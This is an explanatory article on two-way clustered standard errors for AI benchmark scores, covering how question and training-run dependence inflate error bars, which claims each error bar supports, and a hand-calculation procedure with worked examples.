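# Two-way clustered standard errors for AI benchmark results

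## A benchmark result as a grid of questions and training runs

A two-way clustered standard error is an error bar for an average of scores that can be grouped in two overlapping ways. Biostatisticians and economists developed it in the 2000s for data such as company accounts, where figures from the same firm tend to be correlated, as do figures from the same year. AI benchmark results often have the same structure. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring rule. To judge a training recipe, meaning the data, architecture and settings used to make a model, careful researchers run it several times with different random seeds. The seed determines details such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, so each run produces a somewhat different model. When every model answers every question, the scores form a grid of questions and training runs, and the headline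 result is the average over that grid.

Here is a small invented grid, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Question average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Run average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Write $Y_{ij}$ for the score of run $j$ on question $i$, with $N$ questions and $M$ runs (here 4 and 3). The three scores in a row share a question. Question 1 is easy and every run gets it right, while question 4 defeats them all. The four scores in a column share a run, and run 1 simply came out better than run 3. A standard way to write this down is

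$$Y_{ij} = \mu + Q_i + R_j + E_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The question part $Q_i$ is question $i$'s expected score minus $\mu$, and the run part $R_j$ is run $j$'s expected score minus $\mu$. Their variances are $\sigma^2_Q$ and $\sigma^2_R$. The remainder $E_{ij}$, with variance $\sigma^2_E$, combines interaction, which is the tendency of particular runs to do better or worse on particular questions, and answer noise, which is the variation between repeated answers by one run to one question.

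Two scores in the same row tend to be high or low together because both contain $Q_i$. The same is true of two scores in the same column, which both contain $R_j$. The twelve scores above form 66 pairs, of which 12 share a question, 18 share a run and 36 share neither. The two scores in a pair are independent only if they share neither.

### The ordinary standard error

Suppose for the moment that all the scores were independent. Take $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with mean $\bar{s}$. Their variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for right-or-wrong scores works out to $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the mean itself over repetitions of the whole experiment:

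$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}.$$

(Many textbooks divide by $n-1$ when computing the variance. With thousands of scores the difference is negligible.)

We can turn this number into an interval using the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of a single score. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the usual 95% interval is $\bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. If the approximation is good, the interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, which is called 95% coverage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this calculation as the default for language model benchmarks, when most published results had no error bars.

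On the invented grid, the formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/12} = 0.144$ and an interval from 0.22 to 0.78. Twelve scores are far too few for the theorem to help, so the grid only illustrates the arithmetic. The independence assumption is a more serious problem, and more data doesn't fix it.

### Why dependent scores carry less information

The variance of an average of $n$ scores is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of scores, including each score paired with itself, divided by $n^2$. If the scores are independent, only the $n$ self-pairs contribute. The ordinary formula counts only those self-pairs, so it understates the variance when different scores have positive covariances. If ten scores always agree, for example, their average has the same variance as a single score.

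For groups of $m$ scores in which every pair has correlation $\rho$, the true variance of the mean is larger than the ordinary formula suggests by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

*Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) gives a regression version of this factor and points out, following earlier work by Brent Moulton, that it can be large even when the correlation is small. This is a problem for benchmarks because their groups are large. A run that answers 1,000 questions is a group of 1,000 scores. If scores from the same run have a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, and the ordinary standard error is less than a third of what it should be.

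The one-way clustered standard error estimates the missing covariances from the data. A cluster is a group of scores that may depend on one another, and the method assumes that different clusters are independent. Miller's version, for questions that share a text passage, is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \left( \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{c} \sum_{i} \sum_{k \neq i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{k,c} - \bar{s}) \right)^{1/2},$$

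where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of passage $c$. The triple sum runs over every pair of different questions about the same passage. If a model tends to get both right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error comes back. Nobody has to specify how strong the dependence is or what form it takes within a passage, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

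A quicker way to get the same number is to add up the deviations from the mean within each cluster, square each total, sum the squares and divide by $n^2$. Clustering the invented grid by question gives totals of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, whose squares sum to 5. The standard error is $\sqrt{5/144} = 0.186$, up from 0.144.

Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
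|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The standard errors are in points on a 100-point scale. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, and each cluster is one problem translated into ten languages. On DROP, the 95% interval widens from about ±0.9 points to about ±2.6, which is easily larger than many of the gaps on a leaderboard. DROP's 9,622 questions estimate the score about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would, and MGSM's 2,500 items are equivalent to about 700.

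Clustering hardly changes the standard error for RACE-H. The benchmark has only three or four questions per passage, and solving the factor above for $\rho$ suggests a correlation of around 0.1 within a passage, compared with nearly 0.3 between translations of an MGSM problem. The size of the correction depends a good deal on the benchmark, so Miller's figures don't support a general rule such as "multiply by three".

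### Nested groups and crossed groups

Questions are nested within passages because each question belongs to exactly one passage. Nesting can have more levels, for instance if a model answers each question five times. It also occurs on the model side of the grid. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as repeated measurements of the run they came from. Its cost fits all allow for this, some by clustering standard errors by run. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers (which split text into units for a model) and clusters by tokenizer family, as some of the tokenizers differ only in a minor setting.

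All of these need clustering only at the highest level, as Cameron and colleagues advise. Miglioretti and Heagerty (2006) explain why in terms of pairs in *Marginal Modeling of Nonnested Multilevel Data using Standard Software*. Any two answers to the same question also share its passage, so a sum over pairs within passages already includes every dependent pair.

Questions and runs are crossed, meaning that every question appears in every run and neither grouping contains the other. Clustering the invented grid by question allows for dependence within the 12 pairs of results that share a question but treats the 18 pairs that share a run as independent. Clustering by run does the reverse. *Simple formulas for standard errors that cluster by both firm and time* (Thompson, 2011) describes the same limitation for financial data, where clustering on one dimension is valid only if the dependence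 runs along that dimension alone.

In a complete grid, clustering by only questions or only runs misses all the variation that comes from the other. Clustering by question is equivalent to computing an ordinary standard error from the $N$ question averages. Every question average contains the same $M$ runs, so a lucky run raises all of them equally and doesn't change their spread, however large the run parts are. Clustering by run uses only the spread of the $M$ run averages. These all use the same questions, so their spread doesn't reflect whether the set of questions was unusually easy. On the invented grid, clustering by run gives 0.118, which is lower even than the ordinary standard error of 0.144.

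Any grouping that puts every dependent pair into the same cluster must put the whole grid into one cluster. Run 1's answer to question 1 shares a question with run 2's answer to question 1, which shares a run with run 2's answer to question 4, and so on across the grid. With only one cluster, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

Miglioretti and Heagerty measured how much this matters using simulated right-or-wrong outcomes for patients, grouped both by medical provider and by neighborhood. They generated 5,000 data sets with 30 providers, 50 neighborhoods and some dependence within each. For the intercept, the term in their regression that sets the general level of the outcomes, nominal 95% intervals had 77% coverage when they clustered by provider only, 91% when they clustered by neighborhood only, and 94% when they clustered by both.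 With 20 providers and 80 neighborhoods, the two one-way figures were 84% and 85%, and the two-way figure was again 94%. The simulations cover only one family of data, and even the smaller dimension had many more groups than most AI studies have training runs. Still, in both designs, clustering by either dimension alone gave lower coverage than clustering by both. For a benchmark, the two-way method allows for dependence between any two results that share a question or a run.

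### Training runs are not repeated answers

The word "seed" can refer to a training seed, which determines the random choices made in training a model, or a decoding seed, which determines the random choices made when a trained model generates an answer. "Five seeds" in a results table can therefore mean five separately trained models or one model run on the benchmark five times. The grid has five columns only if five models were trained.

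*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between the noise in a model's answers to a fixed question and the noise from the choice of test questions. It also lists training seeds as a further source of variation. Repeated answers reduce only the noise in the answers. Miller advises averaging them for each question before computing a standard error, because pooling all the answers as if they were separate questions would bring back the independence problem. *Trajectory as the Teacher* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, evaluates fixed models with five decoding seeds each and is unusually explicit that the resulting intervals do not cover variation across independent training runs.

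That uncovered part can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling of answers cannot explain the differences between runs. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range exceeded every data or recipe effect they had been trying to interpret.

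Three runs give only a crude idea of the spread, and the paper interprets the pattern more as an occasional failure than as ordinary variation. Much of the drop came from the logic questions, where the weak run scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0, so there is interaction as well as a run part. Still, the three runs' standard deviation of 4.4 points corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.01 within a run, for right-or-wrong scores averaging about 74%. In the example above, even a correlation this small made the ordinary standard error three times too small.

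A study can also collect both kinds of repetition. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two designs of game-playing agent with 30 training seeds each, tested every agent on the same 64 maps, which serve as the questions, and then replayed each test three times with the agent's weights fixed. Any variation between replays of one agent on one map must be answer noise, so the replays make it possible to split the remainder into interaction and answer noise, which can't be done with a single answer per cell.

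### Where the method came from

According to *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2024), three groups proposed two-way clustering independently: Miglioretti and Heagerty in biostatistics, Cameron and colleagues in economics, and Thompson in finance. Citation dates are a little misleading because the work circulated well before journals printed it. *Marginal Modeling of Multilevel Binary Data with Time-Varying Covariates* (Miglioretti and Heagerty, 2003) already had a three-step standard error for clusters that are not nested, and the economists' paper, published in a journal in 2011, began as a working paper (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2006).

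Crossed designs themselves are older. In psycholinguistics, participants all respond to the same words or sentences, so the data form a grid of people by items. Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticized the field for analyses that allowed for chance in the choice of participants but not in the choice of words. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) gave researchers a practical way to model both. Educational testing has a parallel tradition, generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It splits the variance of test scores among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to language models that grade student writing. In the paper's simulated data, agreement between repeated gradings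 by one model with one prompt was .91 to .94, where 1 is complete agreement. The reliability of a single grading fell to .74 when other models and prompt wordings counted as equally acceptable graders.

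## What the error bar is meant to cover

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. A repeat could use the same questions or new ones, and it could test the same trained models or new ones trained from the same recipe with different seeds. Only the factors that the repeat would redraw add to the standard error. Statisticians call these factors random and the others fixed. The choice of which factors to treat as random depends on the claim a researcher wants to make and can't be determined from the scores.

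NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, names the two options for questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance across a wider set of similar questions. For runs, the error bar can cover either the trained models themselves or the training procedure that produced them. The MultiBERTs project, for instance, retrained the language model BERT with many seeds so that researchers could study the training procedure as well as the single published model.

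### Four claims from one grid

Combining the two choices gives four claims. To tell them apart, we have to split the variance of the remainder, $\sigma^2_E$, into $\sigma^2_I$ for interaction and $\sigma^2_A$ for answer noise. The last column of the table gives standard errors, in points on a 100-point scale, for an invented grid of 1,000 questions and five runs. The grid has $\sigma^2_Q = 0.10$, $\sigma^2_R = 0.0004$, $\sigma^2_I = 0.03$ and $\sigma^2_A = 0.06$. These values would fit right-or-wrong scores averaging about 74%, with a standard deviation of two points between runs.

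| Claim about | A repeat would redraw | Variance of the average | Example SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| These questions, these trained models | Answers | $\sigma^2_A/NM$ | 0.35 |
| Questions like these, these trained models | Questions and answers | $\sigma^2_Q/N + \sigma^2_E/NM$ | 1.09 |
| These questions, the recipe | Runs and answers | $\sigma^2_R/M + \sigma^2_E/NM$ | 0.99 |
| Questions like these, the recipe | Questions, runs and answers | $\sigma^2_Q/N + \sigma^2_R/M + \sigma^2_E/NM$ | 1.41 |

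The error bar on the same 5,000 scores is 0.35 or 1.41, depending on the claim. The interaction between questions and models drops out of the error bar only if the repeat keeps both the same questions and the same models, because a new question or a new run creates new question-model pairs.

The table also shows that clustering by question gives the right standard error for a claim about these trained models on questions like these, and clustering by run gives the right one for a claim about the recipe on these specific questions. One-way clustering is inadequate only when the claim generalizes to both new questions and new training runs.

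Generalizability theory requires researchers to make this choice explicitly. In Kishore's simulated data, three language models each grade 120 pieces of student writing under four wordings of the instructions. Averaging the twelve grades for each piece gives a reliability coefficient of .93 if the three models stand in for any capable model, and .98 for the same grades if they are the only graders of interest. The models' disagreements about particular pieces account for 0.051 of the 0.079 error variance in the first case, but count as true variation in the panel's grades in the second. Kishore points out that the higher figure is legitimate only for a claim about that panel.

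Many benchmarks now use a model to grade free-form answers, and every benchmark's instructions have a particular wording. Judges and prompts can form a third and fourth dimension of the grid, and for each one the same decision has to be made about whether the error bar should cover it. Data from one judge and one prompt can't be used to estimate how the score would change under others.

### One commercial model on a public benchmark

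Most published results concern a single model, so the grid has one column. The run contributes the same amount to every score, so no form of clustering can recover its variance. The claim therefore has to be about this model, and it should name the version and the date because providers update models silently, as Lin (2026) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. If one company's model beats another's, the gap may be real and still be weak evidence of which company has the better recipe.

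The choice between these questions and questions like them remains. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gets question $i$ right, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these probabilities. The variance in the ordinary standard error then splits into two terms:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

The term with $p_i(1-p_i)$ is answer noise. The other term is the spread in how hard the questions are for this model, which combines the question part with the interaction. If a claim is only about these questions, its error bar needs to cover only the answer noise. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% every time, so the standard error for those problems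 is zero, yet the ordinary formula uses a variance of 0.25.

In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ordinary interval was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions.

Two tasks with the same score can also have different error bars. A group of models averaged about 83% both on a task about reading small tables and on one about judging formal arguments. On the table task, their results varied less within each question but more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and one answer to each, the ordinary standard error would be about the same for both tasks. For a claim about these questions alone, the table task has the smaller error bar.

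If the model answers each question several times, pooling all the answers gives the wrong interval, whether the claim is about the same problems or new ones. Ye cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues on code evaluation, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. Suppose three quarters of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between problems, the rest comes from noise in the answers, and the model answers each of $N$ problems five times. Pooling divides all the variance by $5N$. For the same problems, only the answer noise counts, so the pooled variance is four times what it should be. For new problems, the variance from difficulty should be divided only by $N$, so the pooled variance is a quarter of what it should be.

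More answers per problem make both claims more precise, but for new problems the gain has a limit. Ye simulated benchmarks of 1,000 problems and estimated, roughly, the share that a model can solve at all. As the number of answers per problem rose from 32 to 512, the typical interval for those problems narrowed from 0.149 to 0.032. Extending the same method to the wider population of problems gave intervals that narrowed from 0.253 to 0.122. Even an analyst who knew every $p_i$ exactly would have needed an interval about 0.057 wide for the wider population, because the choice of problems would still add error.

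### Were the questions ever a sample?

One objection to treating benchmark questions as random is that nobody drew them at random. People write them, copy them from exams, and throw out the ones that seem too easy or ambiguous. If there is no larger population, it's unclear what the term $\sigma^2_Q/N$ describes.

Miller conceptualizes the benchmark's questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population". Jo and Wilson (2025) defend a similar view in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* They argue that the curator defines the population implicitly, because for any mix of questions one can construct a distribution from which they would be independent draws. On this view the formula remains valid, but the population consists of questions that the same curators would have produced by the same methods, and those may not resemble what users ask.

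Jo and Wilson don't extend the defense to wording. A curator's habits of phrasing affect the whole benchmark, so the phrasings are not independent draws from all the natural ways to ask each question. Jo and Wilson compared original and reworded versions of eight tasks on seven open models. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points. A standard error computed from the original questions can't detect a bias that they all share.

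Another reply is to give up the larger population and make claims only about the fixed questions. Ye considers this the right target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. But readers usually want to know about more than those questions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that we almost never care about the particular items, and report the score because we expect it to generalize.

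The objection is correct about how benchmarks are made, and the standard error for "questions like these" is best read as how much the score would vary if the questions were independent draws with the observed spread in difficulty. Using it is usually better than ignoring the choice of questions, but it can be too small or too large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated benchmark took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, ordinary 95% intervals had 58% coverage. When every simulated benchmark had the same mix of combinations, coverage was 99%. Benchmarks whose curators deliberately balance topics are closer to the second design, so the ordinary interval may be too wide for them.

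### Five runs of one recipe

The situation is almost the reverse for the five training runs. A random number generator picks the seeds, so the runs are independent draws from everything the training recipe could produce. The only problem is that five is a small sample.

Anything the five runs have in common is a fixed part of the "recipe." If all five start from the same pretrained model and fine-tune it on the same data, the differences between them reflect only the randomness of fine-tuning. The Greek reasoning experiment described earlier was set up this way, so its 7.7-point range doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different pretrained model. A claim about the method in general would also require runs that start from different pretrained models.

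A team may also train five models and release the best one. Users care about the released model, so the training run is fixed for them, and the error bar shouldn't include variation between runs. But if the team used the benchmark to choose the model, its score is probably too high, and no choice of standard error corrects for that.

### A few dozen related models

Papers often make claims about "language models" after testing a few dozen of them. The columns of the grid are then different models, which are not random draws in the way seeds are, because researchers choose models that are popular, available or cheap to run. The models are also not independent. Developers release several sizes of one design, fine-tune one another's models and train on overlapping data, and Kishore warns that models with overlapping training data can share blind spots. Counting related models as separate evidence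 is an example of what Lin calls pseudoreplication.

Clustering by model family or by developer is the standard response, and it can change the error bar substantially. Suppose a study tests 42 models, seven from each of six families, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The factor from the previous section, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, is then 4, so the 42 models estimate the average across models about as precisely as ten unrelated models would.

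Choosing the level at which to cluster is harder than calculating the standard errors. The usual advice is to cluster at the highest level where scores may be dependent, but higher levels have fewer clusters. Clustering by developer may leave five or six. If developers all train on much the same web text, one could argue that all the scores belong to a single cluster, which makes it impossible to estimate a standard error. There may be no level with many independent clusters.

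Researchers can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. Treating the models as fixed and clustering by question gives a valid error bar for "these 42 models, on questions like these", and readers can judge how far the result is likely to extend. Kishore suggests considering this when there are few models. In the simulated example, the confidence interval for the variance between three models ran from 0.020 to 4.136, which is too wide to tell us much. Lin warns that findings rarely carry over from one model family to another and advises researchers to state the intended scope of a claim before they collect data.

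Questions also come in families, and the effect of choosing the wrong level is easier to measure for them. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu drew repeated sets of 100 problems and found that the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each set came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when it came from ten. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, a method related to clustered standard errors, raised coverage to 85%. Even the template is arguably too low a level, because the benchmark's 250 templates derive from only 100 original questions.

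SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and the repository accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Clustering by repository matters much less there, unless the sample contains very few repositories.

Benchmarks don't always label such groups. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found evidence of local dependence, meaning that answers to some questions remain correlated after accounting for what the test is supposed to measure.

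### A benchmark that contains every question of interest

Sometimes the questions are the whole population of interest, not a sample from it. A company whose phone system handles 200 kinds of request might test a model on all 200. The choice of questions then adds nothing to the standard error, however much the requests differ in difficulty.

Intermediate cases need a finite-population correction. If a study picks $N$ questions at random from a pool of $N_{\text{pool}}$, the question term is multiplied by $1 - N/N_{\text{pool}}$. For example, only ten SWE-bench repositories have at least five tasks, so if a study samples eight of them, the correction leaves just a fifth of the variance between repositories. When Qiu left such corrections out, predictions of how much the standard deviation would grow with fewer sources were wrong by 13% to 35%.

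Xu and Yap (2024) show in *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* that, for data arranged in a grid, clustering on a dimension is justified only if the study sampled that dimension's groups from a larger population or assigned a treatment group by group. For a recipe tested on a complete list of questions, that means clustering by run alone. They suspect that economists report two-way standard errors more often than necessary.

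With one-way clustering, treating a finite population as infinite can only make the standard error too large, at least in big samples, so unnecessary clustering is conservative. Xu and Yap prove that this isn't true of two-way clustering, where the estimated standard error can be too small and collecting more data doesn't fix it.

Their explanation comes down to a subtraction. Suppose both the questions and the models are fixed, and let $d_{ij}$ be the gap between model $j$'s expected score on question $i$ and the overall mean. These gaps are the same in every repeat, so they should contribute nothing to the variance. The formulas cannot distinguish them from random variation and include them anyway. When we cluster by question, they enter as squared row totals, which are never negative, so the mistake is on the safe side. The two-way estimator adds the squared row totals to the squared column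 totals, then subtracts the squares of the individual cells to avoid counting them twice. The gaps therefore contribute, before division by the squared number of scores,

$$\sum_i\Big(\sum_j d_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_j\Big(\sum_i d_{ij}\Big)^2 - \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2,$$

which is negative if the gaps cancel within rows and columns. Take two questions and two models, where model 1 always solves only question 1 and model 2 always solves only question 2. Every gap is 0.5 or −0.5, and every row and column adds up to zero. The expression equals −1, so the estimated variance is −1/16. The true variance is zero, because the answers never change. With some answer noise, the estimate could be positive and still too small.

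Xu and Yap simulated a population with this kind of cancellation 5,000 times. Nominal 95% intervals from the two-way estimator had 91.6% coverage. Davezies and colleagues proposed a more cautious version in 2018 that leaves out the subtraction, and its intervals had 97.6% coverage. In large samples, its standard error is never too small, but it can be much too large. Xu and Yap adjust that version by using known characteristics (for a benchmark, perhaps a question's topic or length) to predict and remove some of the fixed gaps. In a simulation on a complete 50-by-50 grid, the true standard deviation was 0.040. The two-way standard error averaged 0.062, the version without the subtraction 0.066, and the adjusted version 0.044, with 98% coverage for the adjusted version.

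Researchers can also keep the usual estimator if they assume that the fixed gaps are positively correlated within groups. Xu and Yap consider this reasonable in most applications, and it seems reasonable for most benchmark averages. Hard questions are hard for nearly every model, so the row totals are large and the expression above is positive. If the runs come from fresh seeds, the supply of possible runs is unlimited and there is almost no danger of underestimation. If the question set is also complete, the two-way variance is more likely to be too large, by roughly $\sigma^2_Q/N$. Underestimation is a more realistic concern when both questions and models are fixed and the grid holds differences between two systems' scores, because the difficulty common to both systems cancels out and leaves mostly interaction.

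## The two-way clustered variance and how to compute it

Splitting each score into its parts gives the size of the error bar for a claim about how a recipe performs on questions like those in a benchmark.

Suppose five runs of one recipe each answer $N = 500$ questions once, with variances $\sigma^2_Q = 0.16$, $\sigma^2_R = 0.0004$ and $\sigma^2_E = 0.0796$. These add up to 0.24, the variance of a right-or-wrong score that averages 60%. Differences between runs can still matter, even though the run parts have a standard deviation of only 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 40 points for the question parts.

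### From the parts of a score to the variance of the average

The split requires few assumptions. *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (Hounyo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models each score in the grid as a function of three independent random variables: one for its row, one for its column and one for the individual cell. The function can take any form, so one run may be unusually good at geometry, or hard questions may produce noisier answers.

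The question parts, run parts and remainders, defined as before, are all uncorrelated with one another. $Q_i$ and $R_j$ come from independent draws. The remainder has an expected value of zero for any given question and for any given run, because the definitions have already removed those averages. Two remainders in the same row share only their question. Once we fix the question they are independent, each with mean zero, so their covariance is zero, and the same argument works for a column. (Uncorrelated remainders may still depend on each other in other ways. That leaves the variance of the average unchanged but can change the shape of its distribution.)

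Averaging the scores over the grid averages each part separately:

$$\bar{Y} - \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Q_i + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j R_j + \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j} E_{ij}.$$

The variances of uncorrelated terms add up, and the variance of an average of $n$ uncorrelated terms is the variance of one term divided by $n$. This gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_Q}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{NM}.$$

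In the example, the three terms are 0.00032, 0.00008 and 0.00003184. Their sum is 0.00043184, and its square root is 0.0208, or 2.08 points. One-way clustering leaves out one of the terms, as the table shows.

| Treatment of the 2,500 scores | Variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | $(\sigma^2_Q + \sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E)/NM$ | 0.98 |
| Clustered by run only | $\sigma^2_R/M + \sigma^2_E/NM$ | 1.06 |
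| Clustered by question only | $\sigma^2_Q/N + \sigma^2_E/NM$ | 1.88 |
| Clustered both ways | $\sigma^2_Q/N + \sigma^2_R/M + \sigma^2_E/NM$ | 2.08 |

Treating the scores as independent would give a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points, where the true standard error calls for about ±4.1. If the average is normally distributed, the narrower interval contains the true value in only 64% of repeated experiments. (Both widths use the multiplier 1.96. An interval estimated from five runs needs a larger one.)

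### What more questions and more runs can reduce

The question term measures random variation from the choice of questions. It shrinks only with more questions, because every run uses the same set. The run term measures random variation from training, which only more runs can reduce. Adding either questions or runs reduces the remainder term, which is already the smallest of the three here.

Doubling the benchmark to 1,000 questions would lower the standard error from 2.08 to 1.60 points, while doubling the number of runs to ten would lower it only to 1.94. The standard error can't fall below $\sqrt{0.0004/5}$, or 0.89 points, with five runs and unlimited questions, or below 1.79 points with 500 questions and unlimited runs.

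The ordinary standard error has no such limit, so it becomes more misleading as the benchmark grows. With 50,000 questions and five runs, it would be 0.10 points, when the true figure is 0.91. Cameron and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated regressions. They used 20 clusters in one dimension and raised the number of observations in each from 20 to 50 and then 100. A test that treated the errors as independent should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time, but it did so 34%, 51% and 63% of the time.

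MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2020) give the general result in *Wild Bootstrap and Asymptotic Inference with Multiway Clustering*. When scores depend on a shared row or column, the standard error shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of clusters in the smaller dimension, not the number of observations. In most benchmark grids, the smaller dimension is the runs.

The three terms don't include the effect of choices that stay fixed throughout, such as the sampling temperature or the scoring method. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), this effect shrinks only if researchers average over several designs. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting how much the result changes when these choices change. If the same faulty checker scored all 2,500 answers in the example, its bias would remain no matter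 how many questions or runs the team added.

### Counting the pairs

Adding up the covariances over all ordered pairs of scores gives the same variance and leads directly to an estimator. The example has $2{,}500^2 = 6{,}250{,}000$ pairs.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Covariance | Number × covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score with itself | 2,500 | 0.24 | 600 |
| Same question, different runs | 10,000 | 0.16 | 1,600 |
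| Same run, different questions | 1,247,500 | 0.0004 | 499 |
| Different question and run | 4,990,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2,699, and dividing it by 6,250,000 gives 0.00043184 again. The ordinary standard error includes only the 600 from the scores' own variances. Two scores from the same run have a correlation of less than 0.002, but there are so many of these pairs that together they contribute almost as much as the scores' own variances.

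The covariances are unknown in practice, so the Cameron–Gelbach–Miller estimator replaces each one with the product of the two scores' deviations from the overall average, $e_{ij} = Y_{ij} - \bar{Y}$. A single product is a very poor estimate of a covariance, but the sum of many products can be a good estimate of the sum of their covariances. The estimator keeps the product if the two scores share a question or a run, and otherwise sets it to zero. Keeping every product would make the estimate zero, as it did when the whole grid was one cluster.

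It would be slow to go through six million pairs one by one, and there is no need to. If we add up the deviations in a row and square the total, the result contains every product of two scores in that row. Summing these squares over rows therefore covers all pairs that share a question, and doing the same with columns covers all pairs that share a run. In a grid with one answer per cell, the only pairs that share both are the scores paired with themselves. These are now in both sums, so we subtract them once:

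$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{(NM)^2}\left[\sum_i\Big(\sum_j e_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_j\Big(\sum_i e_{ij}\Big)^2 - \sum_{i,j} e_{ij}^2\right].$$

Each of the three sums, divided by $(NM)^2$, is a one-way clustered variance in its own right. The formula is therefore the variance clustered by question, plus the variance clustered by run, minus the variance with every cell as its own cluster:

$$\hat{V} = \hat{V}_{\text{question}} + \hat{V}_{\text{run}} - \hat{V}_{\text{cell}}.$$

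MacKinnon and colleagues give a simple reason for the subtraction. If all the scores were independent, the three variances would be about equal in a large grid. Adding two of them would then give twice the right variance, and subtracting the third corrects this.

The method extends to more dimensions, for example when several judges grade every answer. With three dimensions, Cameron and colleagues add the three variances clustered on one dimension, subtract the three clustered on combinations of two, and add back the one clustered on all three. Each pair of observations that shares a cluster in at least one dimension is still counted once. The formula has seven terms, and the number roughly doubles with each further dimension.

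### A calculation by hand

For a complete grid with one answer per cell, the steps are:

1. Compute the average of all $NM$ scores and subtract it from each score.
2. Add up the deviations for each question, square each total and sum the squares. Call the result $A$.
3. Do the same for each run. Call the result $B$.
4. Square each individual deviation and sum the squares. Call the result $C$.
5. Compute $(A + B - C)/(NM)^2$ and take the square root.

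The invented grid of four questions and three runs is a good test case for code. Its average is 0.5, so every deviation is 0.5 or −0.5.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total | Total squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
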